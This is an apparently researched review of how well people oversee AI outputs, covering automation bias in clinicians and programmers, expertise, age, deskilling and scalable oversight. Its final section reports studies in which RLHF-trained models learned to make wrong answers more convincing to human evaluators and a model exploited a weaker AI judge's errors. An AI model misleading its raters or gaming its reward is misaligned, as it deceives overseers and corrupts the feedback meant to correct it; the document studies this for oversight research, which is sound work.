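Kaufman and Murali measured how explanations affect error detection by attaching plain-English comments to some of the assertions. Programmers judged assertions no more accurately with a comment than without one, even when the comment was exactly right. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked made programmers more confident but no more accurate, even though they could read the code themselves. Confidence was reliably higher with these incomplete comments, at 4.25 compared with 3.99 with no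 comment. Accuracy was 54% with incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, a difference that the researchers treat as anecdotal.

### Why using AI often may not be enough

People learn where an AI fails only if they find out about its failures. Suppose a gym uses a class-scheduling function that the agent wrote, and it shows two back-to-back classes as one long booking. The manager may blame a typing error or not notice at all. The programmer who accepted the code never hears about the error, so she counts the code as another success, and the agent seems more reliable to her than it is.

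The failures an overseer notices are mostly those that crash a program or fail a check, so she learns about errors she would have caught anyway. Participants in the coding-agent experiment did better in the second round, but they had just seen which of their solutions were wrong. People who use an agent at work seldom get that information.

Programming skill comes from writing and debugging code. A programmer who has spent a day tracing a fault to a misplaced "or equal to" knows the mistake and the input that reveals it, and she can use that knowledge to check code written by a person or an AI. If she leaves most of the coding to an agent, she will get less of this practice. One of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment already felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

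## Does expertise in the subject protect against wrong AI outputs?

In medicine, unlike in programming, researchers can study subject expertise separately from technical skill. Experiments with clinicians suggest that experience makes them less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion. Experienced clinicians still follow some wrong suggestions, though, and they also reject some correct ones.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

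Sánchez (2026) examines an early benchmark by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast looks. With each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

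| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half wrong.

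Sánchez warns against treating these figures as estimates for real screening. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The low stakes may have made the radiologists less careful than usual, but the frequent errors could have made them more careful by giving them a reason to distrust the AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on brain scans. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with its false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced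 readers.

The inexperienced readers did just as well as the very experienced ones until the AI misled them. If that is typical, testing how well people read scans on their own would not identify those who resist wrong advice. But each group had so few readers that one unusually stubborn expert could account for much of the result.

Experience seems to help less when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten professional readers from the British breast-screening service. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark when working without AI, but 39% when working with it. A reader can check a mark by looking at one spot, but has to search the whole image to check that the AI missed nothing. The researchers deliberately chose images with many AI errors, so the drop could be smaller in ordinary screening.

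Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. According to the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. The review also found that clinicians' expertise was one of four factors that clearly influenced the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

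### Students, trainees and qualified clinicians

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Participants judged whether X-rays of hands, arms and elbows showed an injury or disease. They first answered without the AI, then saw its heat map, and finally saw its yes-or-no diagnosis and confidence level. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study.

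| Change in accuracy after all AI feedback | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| AI wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified radiographers gained about as much as the students from correct feedback and lost less than half as much from incorrect feedback. If they had just been more reluctant to listen to the AI, they should have gained less too. Students reported that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the radiographers.

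The evidence is weak, however. Each participant saw only three examinations, 43% of participants used a phone to view them, and the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant. The students made 53 decisions after a wrong AI diagnosis and the radiographers made 39, so the 5.3-point gap amounts to two or three decisions.

Unusually, the AI also made its mistakes on examinations where participants did comparatively well. Before seeing any feedback, participants were right about 62% of the time on examinations that the AI got wrong, and 49% of the time on those it got right. This gave them a fair chance of correcting the AI. An overseer would have much less chance with an AI that fails on cases people also find hard.

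Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied a tool that reads a child's medical notes, underlines behaviour that fits the official criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians reviewed four real cases each, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. The clinicians made the right decision in 62.5% of cases when the tool's suggestion was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong. The result depended heavily on whether the clinicians had completed their medical training.

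| Right decisions | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Wrong suggestions harmed trainees' decisions much more than those of trained clinicians, a statistically significant difference (p = .031). Leroy and colleagues conclude that training makes clinicians more sceptical of the tool, sometimes too sceptical. The evidence that they are sometimes too sceptical is weak, because trained clinicians made only two fewer right decisions than trainees when the suggestion was right.

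The first part depends on ten decisions about two children. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes saying that the child had autism, while the tool suggested the child did not. Four of the six clinicians who used the tool still got the diagnosis wrong, as did three of the six who worked without it. This case may have tested how carefully clinicians read the notes more than their clinical expertise.

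Clinicians also felt more confident with the tool, averaging 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.09 without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058). They were no more accurate with the tool, getting 57% of cases right, compared with 67% without it. Their confidence was no lower when the tool was wrong.

The trained clinicians were much more confident than the trainees (1.48 compared with 0.92) but hardly more accurate overall (64% compared with 60%). They may have resisted the wrong suggestions because they were more willing to trust their own judgment. However, high self-confidence also leads to under-reliance on AI.

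### Becoming more confident without looking again

An AI can influence people even when they don't change their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging rated 223 breasts. Four weeks later, the residents rated the same breasts again while seeing an AI's findings and their own earlier ratings.

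The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings. In another 14.6% they kept the category and changed only their confidence. Across all readings, confidence went up 372 times and down 57 times.

Residents had to give a reason for each change. They attributed 37% of category changes to a finding they had overlooked until they saw the AI's output, and 32% to trusting the AI over their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, they cited trust in the AI 83% of the time and an overlooked finding 6% of the time. In the latter cases, they seem to have taken the AI's output as reassurance, often without seeing anything new in the image.

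The residents' exact agreement with two expert radiologists barely changed with AI, rising from 46.6% to 47.6%. But the AI helped with the more serious decisions. Residents identified 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy, up from 72%, without raising more false alarms.

Unearned confidence still matters for oversight, because a resident who makes the same mistake as the AI loses her reason to ask a colleague. Cîrlig and colleagues note that no comparison group reread the images without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the images twice. They also didn't test experienced radiologists, who may be just as easily reassured.

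### Why experience did not predict who gains from AI

The largest of these studies seems to contradict the others. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart. The researchers defined the error as the distance between an estimate and a reference value, and a radiologist's gain as the number of points by which AI reduced that error.

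Yu and colleagues found that the effect of AI assistance on radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain. When they used all three factors to split radiologists into a group expected to gain more and a group expected to gain less, the first group gained 0.07 points on average and the second gained 0.09.

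The size of the AI's error mattered far more. The AI reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points when its estimate was within 20 points of the reference value, and increased it by 16.8 points when its estimate was more than 80 points off.

This study and the mammography experiment may differ because the AI was wrong at different rates. In Yu and colleagues' data, the AI was within 20 points in about 176,000 data points and more than 80 off in only 371, so an average over all of them is a poor measure of how people handle serious errors. Suppose the percentages from the mammography experiment held whatever the AI's error rate. If 30% of its suggestions were wrong, as in the 40 test cases, the very experienced radiologists' better resistance to wrong suggestions would add 7.7 points to their lead over the inexperienced ones in overall accuracy. If 2% were wrong, it would add only 0.5 points,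 which a study could easily miss.

The two studies also measured different things. Yu and colleagues asked who improves most with AI, but an organisation choosing an overseer mainly wants to know who will do best with it. In their results, the radiologists who were most accurate alone were generally still the most accurate with AI. Those with the smallest errors alone were off by about 8 points with AI, compared with about 15 for those with the largest. A skilled radiologist can therefore be the better overseer even if AI helps her no more than it helps others.

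The studies also compared different groups. Yu and colleagues compared qualified radiologists with one another, while the radiography and autism studies compared students or trainees with fully trained professionals. Expertise may matter a lot in the early years and much less after that.

Yu and colleagues identified regression to the mean as a statistical problem that may have misled earlier researchers. A radiologist who does worse than usual on a set of X-rays through bad luck will probably do better when she reads them again with AI, even if the AI is useless. If researchers use her first results both to label her a weak reader and to calculate her gain, weak readers will seem to benefit most from AI. When Yu and colleagues deliberately calculated the results this way, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.3 points of benefit. When they used separate X-rays to measure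 skill and gain, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

This trap does not explain every study in which beginners gain more, since many researchers group people by years of experience rather than scores. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several such studies, though many had only one reader in a group. Beginners may also have more room to improve when the AI is much better than they are.

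### Experts who reject right advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. When the dermatologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 86%. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%.

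The dermatologists corrected 139 mistakes and abandoned 82 right answers, a net gain of 57, or about 1% of roughly 5,350 classifications. Their high self-reliance was mostly a general reluctance to switch rather than good judgment. They abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice 14% of the time and a wrong answer to follow right advice 10% of the time, so these figures are no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. Küper and colleagues do report that right advice influenced the dermatologists very slightly more than wrong advice overall. Dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI slightly less.

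Other clinicians were much less reluctant to follow wrong AI advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this result with the one for dermatologists and suggests that the participants' expertise and the type of task may explain the difference.

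Rejecting advice does the most harm when the AI is usually right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at a hospital in Seoul to diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and then three months later with an AI that was right on 95 of them.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
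| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their first one | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Final diagnosis right after rejecting the AI's | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

The professors were the best diagnosticians without AI, but the senior residents overtook them with it, mainly because the residents accepted more of its corrections. The three professors got 269 of their 300 combined diagnoses right. They would have got 285 right by copying the AI every time.

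When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was still right more often than that of junior residents who did the same (42% versus 17%). If a hospital sent every such disagreement to a second doctor, the professors' objections would reveal an AI error more often. However, there were only three professors, so these percentages depend on a few people, and everyone may have learned something in the three months between sessions.

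Experts sometimes also abandon a correct answer that the AI agrees with. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes doctors who looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the food pipe. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one despite a correct AI suggestion (p = .042).

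In the ear study, doctors changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one 46 times, and in 33 of these the AI had agreed with their first diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 changes to ordinary variation over the three months rather than to the AI. People do change their minds for no particular reason when they judge the same image twice. Another possible explanation is that experts distrust the AI so much that its agreement makes them doubt themselves.

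### Can relying on AI wear away expertise?

If experience helps people resist wrong outputs, an AI that takes over their work could make them worse at overseeing it. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual account of how this would happen. Doctors who hand a task to software get less practice and less correction of their mistakes, and their job shifts from doing the task to supervising it. Trainees may never develop the skill.

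Sánchez found only one study that measured such a loss directly. Budzyń and colleagues examined the colonoscopy records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI that points out possible growths, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

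The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The result is worrying for oversight because a doctor who overlooks growths without AI may also overlook those that the AI fails to mark. But the researchers did not assign colonoscopies at random, so the patients examined after the AI arrived may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts, and Sánchez notes that the cause may be behavioural or organisational. For example, doctors who had got used to the AI's prompts might have searched less actively without losing any skill.

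Someone whose skill has faded needs practice without AI, but someone whose attention has lapsed may need only a reason to start searching again. The British Society of Echocardiography's position statement on AI in heart ultrasound, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, warns that operators who don't have to stay actively involved may disengage, making errors more likely than if they intervened regularly.

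Sánchez proposes that hospitals look into two possible warning signs: how often clinicians override the AI, and how well they perform when tested without it. Neither is a proven measure of safety. A falling override rate, for instance, could mean the AI has improved.

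## Do older and younger overseers differ?

Clinical experience takes years to build, so the clinicians who best resist wrong AI suggestions are probably older on average than those who follow them. But age itself isn't necessarily an advantage, since a 55-year-old who retrained last year has little clinical experience. To find out whether age matters, researchers have to separate its effect from those of experience and other factors that usually come with age, and few have managed to.

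### What "age" can mean

Age could affect oversight in three ways. First, attention and memory change as people age. Working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, tends to decline, and an overseer needs it to compare an AI's summary of a letter with the letter itself. Second, people of the same generation grew up with the same technology and may share habits because of it. Third, older people have usually had more years to learn their job.

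These explanations have different consequences for an employer. If ageing makes people worse at checking, today's young overseers will eventually get worse too. If the difference comes from a generation's habits, young overseers may still have their current habits at 60. If it comes from experience, people of any age can gain that, given enough time.

A single survey can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, because everyone who is 24 this year was born at about the same time. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years, or compare today's 24-year-olds with those of the next decade. They can separate the effects of experience from those of age in one survey, but only if they ask about experience and find enough experienced young people and inexperienced older ones.

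The effect of age on oversight can be difficult to separate from the effects of cognitive ability and experience with AI. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes a study of moral dilemmas with 56 younger and 74 older adults. The younger adults did better on every cognitive test except vocabulary, and far more of them had used a language model (84% compared with 12%). If one group had been better at judging AI outputs, either difference might have explained it. Comparing people with similar experience would hardly have helped, because only nine of the older adults had used a language model and only nine of the younger ones had not.

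Older and younger adults did not differ significantly in how much they trusted AI, but the older adults were more confident in their own moral judgments. An older overseer with the same confidence might overrule an AI more often. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how well the overseer's confidence matches their accuracy, which moral dilemmas can't measure because they have no agreed right answer.

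### How a study can credit age with the effect of experience

Suppose 200 people, half under 35 and half over 55, check insurance letters that an AI has drafted. Those who have worked in insurance catch 60% of the errors and the others catch 40%, whatever their age.

| | Under 35 | Over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Have worked in insurance | 20 people, 60% caught | 80 people, 60% caught |
| Have not worked in insurance | 80 people, 40% caught | 20 people, 40% caught |
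| Whole group | 44% caught | 56% caught |

A study that recorded only age would show that older overseers catch 12 percentage points more of the errors. An employer who therefore hired older people from outside insurance would get overseers who catch 40% of errors.

A study that leaves out experience can also miss a real effect of ageing. Suppose slower attention makes everyone over 55 catch five percentage points fewer errors, which leaves those with experience catching 55% and those without catching 35%. The older group would still catch 51% overall, compared with 44% for the younger group. The study would show an advantage for older people even though ageing had made each of them worse at catching errors.

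Researchers can likewise mistake the effects of self-efficacy for those of age. If people who feel capable with new software check for longer and find more errors, and younger overseers are more likely to feel capable, researchers who don't measure self-efficacy will attribute the younger group's results to age.

### Age in acceptance surveys

In the UTAUT acceptance model, age is a moderator, meaning it changes how strongly one factor affects another. Venkatesh and colleagues found that ease of use had a stronger effect on intention to use a system among older workers, especially those with little experience of it. Usefulness had a stronger effect among younger workers. For example, a one-point rise in a tool's rated ease of use might raise a 60-year-old's intention to use it by 0.4 points and a 30-year-old's by 0.2. This would not mean that the 60-year-old finds tools harder to use or is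 less willing to use them.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, examined whether people of different ages rate automotive AI differently. They analysed answers from 478 people recruited online, who read about cars that used AI to plan a route, park or steer. Participants then rated, among other things, how easy the systems would be to learn, how much the systems would improve their driving and whether they would use them. The table shows the odds of a higher rating in one group relative to another, calculated from the survey's coefficients. A value of 1 means no difference.

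| | Easy to learn | Useful | Would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30–45, compared with 18–30 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–65, compared with 18–30 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Had driven with such systems, compared with those who had not | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Only one of the six age comparisons in the table is statistically significant. People aged 30 to 45 expected learning to be easier than people aged 18 to 30 did (p = .034), and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from just above 1 to almost 3. This is hard to reconcile with the common idea that the youngest adults find new technology easiest. Neither older group differed significantly from the youngest on usefulness. All three differences for experience are significant.

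Dorsch and Deroy analysed age and experience separately, so their age result has the same weakness as the insurance example. People aged 30 to 45 may have been more likely to own a recent car with these systems, which could explain why they expected learning to be easy. The survey also excluded the 15 participants aged 65 or over, and older people who take paid online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology. Age differences among the general public could therefore be larger.

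Kelley and colleagues modeled Americans' trust in generative AI and their expectation that it would make mistakes. Demographics, including age, gender and income, together accounted for less than 4% of the variability, so the researchers left them out of the published analysis. Age alone therefore can't have contributed much, though it might still matter indirectly. If older people trust generative AI less because they find it less useful, part of the effect of age could appear in the analysis as an effect of usefulness.

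### Experiments with imperfect automation

Long before chatbots became common, psychologists were comparing how older and younger adults use unreliable automation. They disagree about which group relies on it too much.

According to the 2019 paper *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, earlier experiments show that older adults tend to trust imperfect automation too much and suffer more from its mistakes. The paper suggests that declining working memory may be responsible, since it may make it harder to notice an error, keep track of how often the system has failed, and think of another course of action. Yet in the opinion surveys the paper describes, older adults were more negative about self-driving cars than younger ones. Choosing overseers by their stated scepticism could therefore select people who over-rely on automation in practice.

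An experiment on luggage screening suggests the opposite. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, 45 young and 45 older adults searched simulated X-ray images of luggage, some with an automated aid. The aid had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, for a sensitivity (d') of about 2.0. Anyone could have matched that sensitivity by always repeating the aid's verdict. The aid improved sensitivity only among the young adults, which suggests that the older adults used it too little. The older adults considered it no less reliable than the young adults did, so a questionnaire about its reliability would not have revealed the difference.

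Workload may explain some of the disagreement. In *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use*, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) gave younger and older adults an aid that was right 70% of the time and varied their workload. They measured compliance (acting on the aid's alerts) and reliance (holding back when there is no alert). Under high workload, younger adults complied more, even when this harmed their performance. Workload did not change how much older adults complied or relied. An experiment that compares the two groups at only one workload could therefore miss a difference that appears at another.

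The result is evidence against the idea that only older people rely on automation when they have too much to do. It doesn't show that older overseers cope better with pressure, because if someone follows an aid at the same rate however busy they are, that rate may be sensible or far too high.

*Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, found that older and younger adults relied on automation to different degrees, although their trust in the aid did not differ. The thesis attributed the difference in reliance to how heavy the workload felt to each group. If this explanation is right, an employer could reduce the difference by giving people more time for each case.

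Other studies compared trust or opinions. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment on self-driving cars from the 2019 paper, in which adults aged 18 to 51 lowered their trust more after a failure than adults aged 65 to 87 did, though overall trust was similar. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, a study of the signals that automated vehicles show to pedestrians, older participants trusted the signals more than younger ones did. But *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments* reports that younger adults had a more favourable opinion of automation, although younger, middle-aged and older adults performed about equally well.

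The tasks in these experiments are quite different from reviewing generated text. A luggage screener looks for one kind of object with the help of a simple alert. Someone checking a chatbot's answer has to decide which claims to doubt, and may be able to draw on vocabulary and general knowledge, which decline less with age than working memory does.

### Older and younger readers of chatbot answers

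Few researchers, if any, have counted how many errors older and younger people catch in chatbot answers. Cohn and colleagues showed people answers of this kind, but none contained errors. They analysed data from 1,485 American adults who each read 20 answers, supposedly from a language model, about cooking, travel, careers, health disorders and medications. Participants rated how accurate and how risky each answer was, and said whether they would check it against another source.

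Age made no overall difference to people's intention to check answers, but it did affect which topics they intended to check. A person one standard deviation older than average had 40% higher odds of reporting a stronger intention to check answers about medication and 15% higher odds for health disorders, but 24% lower odds for cooking and about 10% lower odds for travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people see more risk in medical answers because they are more likely to be ill or take several medicines. This explanation depends on how much a wrong answer could hurt the reader, so it may not apply to an overseer who checks answers written for someone else.

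The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, and the oldest, aged 58 to 77, rated the answers as less accurate than the two groups in between did. Every answer was correct as far as the researchers knew, so the lower ratings were unwarranted doubt. The experiment can't show whether these two groups would have been better at spotting wrong answers.

Cohn and colleagues also tested whether age in years or generation better predicted the ratings. Generation better predicted the accuracy ratings, and age better predicted the intention to check. Generation may have done better on accuracy only because the model assumed a straight-line effect of age, which can't fit ratings that rise in middle age and then fall. A curved effect of age might have fitted as well, so the comparison can't establish that upbringing shapes the accuracy ratings. The researchers suggest that the youngest adults were more doubtful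 because they knew more about AI's mistakes, but this is a guess, because the study did not measure each person's experience of technology.

Studies of online misinformation include false claims, though people wrote or shared most of these without AI. According to Lyons (2026), in *Misinformation and the Aging American*, older Americans often identify falsehoods correctly in surveys, yet they read and share more unreliable content online. He attributes this to their motives and circumstances rather than an inability to recognise false claims. If the same applies to AI outputs, a test of error detection could overestimate how carefully an older person checks them in everyday use.

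In *The age of misinformation*, Ramos and Van Boven (2026) used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell true information from false and how much they favor claims that suit their political side. They report greater partisan bias among older people. The same method would work for AI outputs if researchers recorded experience as well as age.

### Is age a reason to choose an overseer?

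Many oversight experiments can't show whether older and younger overseers differ because their participants were mainly young. The participants in the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were all between 19 and 35. In the X-ray experiment by Rainey and colleagues, 50 of the 94 participants were 25 or younger and only seven were over 45. The qualified radiographers in that experiment coped better with wrong advice than the students did, but they were almost certainly older. Experience is the more plausible reason for their advantage, though the comparison doesn't rule out age.

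There is very little direct evidence on age and error detection, and it gives no good grounds for preferring older or younger overseers. The earlier experiments on automation found that older adults relied on it too much in some tasks and too little in others, and the recent surveys measured beliefs and intentions.

Even if the groups differed on average, age would be a poor guide to an individual's sensitivity. Suppose future experiments showed that younger overseers score 0.3 standard deviations higher in sensitivity on average, and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A randomly chosen older overseer would still outscore a randomly chosen younger one about 42% of the time.

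## What happens when the AI is more skilled than the person checking it?

An overseer is poorly placed to check an AI that is better at the task than she is. The professors in the ear study by Yi and colleagues would have got more diagnoses right by copying the AI every time. But someone who always copies the AI will never notice its mistakes. If developers use an overseer's verdicts to train the AI, her own mistakes can affect what it learns.

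### How an AI learns from raters' mistakes

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate any output. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

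This process rewards outputs that people approve of, whether or not they are correct. If raters tend to approve wrong answers that quote statistics, the reward model will score those answers highly and the first model will learn to produce more of them. One careless rating has little effect among thousands, but the model can learn to exploit a mistake that most raters make.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small language models with rewards meant to imitate human judgment, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training without saying which were which. There were two tasks:

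- Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the model's answer, its argument and the passage.
- Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run their own tests.

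The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong outputs more convincing. Wen and colleagues used two different reward models for the reading task, so the table has two columns for that task.

| | Reading, reward model built for the task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
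| All verdicts that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Evaluators also approved more wrong outputs with high confidence. Those in the reading task more often reported being 100% sure, while the programmers more often reported 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers were more cautious because they knew the problems were hard.

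The programmers were misled despite their experience with Python, possibly because of how the researchers trained the model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Better programmers might have approved fewer wrong programs, but Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability.

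### Doubts about the training

A later re-examination weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only the beginning of the passage during training, and in about 87% of cases that excerpt did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

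Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model that could read the whole passage. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators face similar limits.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment. Wen and colleagues' results are still good evidence that an AI's wrong outputs can become more convincing to people with relevant skills and little time, but weaker evidence about how often normal training would cause this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

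Evidence from AI judges supports this concern. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI. The model learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which made it worse at solving the problems. This happened faster with an even weaker judge. No people took part, so the experiment can't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit human errors.

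### Testing help for people who are not experts

To test whether a method helps less skilled overseers, researchers need tasks that those overseers can't do but somebody else can. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching. It places the AI between non-experts, who can't reliably do the task or check the AI without help, and experts, who can. The non-experts work with the AI using the method being tested, and experts then score the result. The method works if the non-experts come close to what experts would have achieved.

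*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to people who want an AI to build software but lack the expertise to specify it fully or check the result.

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Their less encouraging explanation for the original result is that many people may have succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model. This works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

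Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language). Few participants could answer the questions unaided. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. The model's direct answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and participants got 72 of these 192 questions right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions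 would not work against a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same AI, that they could research to check its answer. People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%, so neither group did better than if they had copied the AI's answers. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. More time to check is not enough if people mainly use it to find reasons to believe the AI.

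### How critiques and debates are meant to help

A critique is more specific than a list of questions because it points to a fault the overseer can check. In the coding-agent experiment, for example, the class-scheduling function wrongly merged back-to-back classes. If a second AI tells the programmer that the function fails when one class ends at 10 and another begins at 10, she can run that example and see the error, even if she would never have thought of it herself.

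When an AI is more skilled than the person checking it, the person may accept its critique without testing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation along with the answer may always defer to the assistant. But an assistant can be useful without being more accurate than the person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking assistant that was less accurate than human raters on the hardest cases. The researchers reasoned that it might still help the raters, because it supplied search results and quotations they could judge for themselves.

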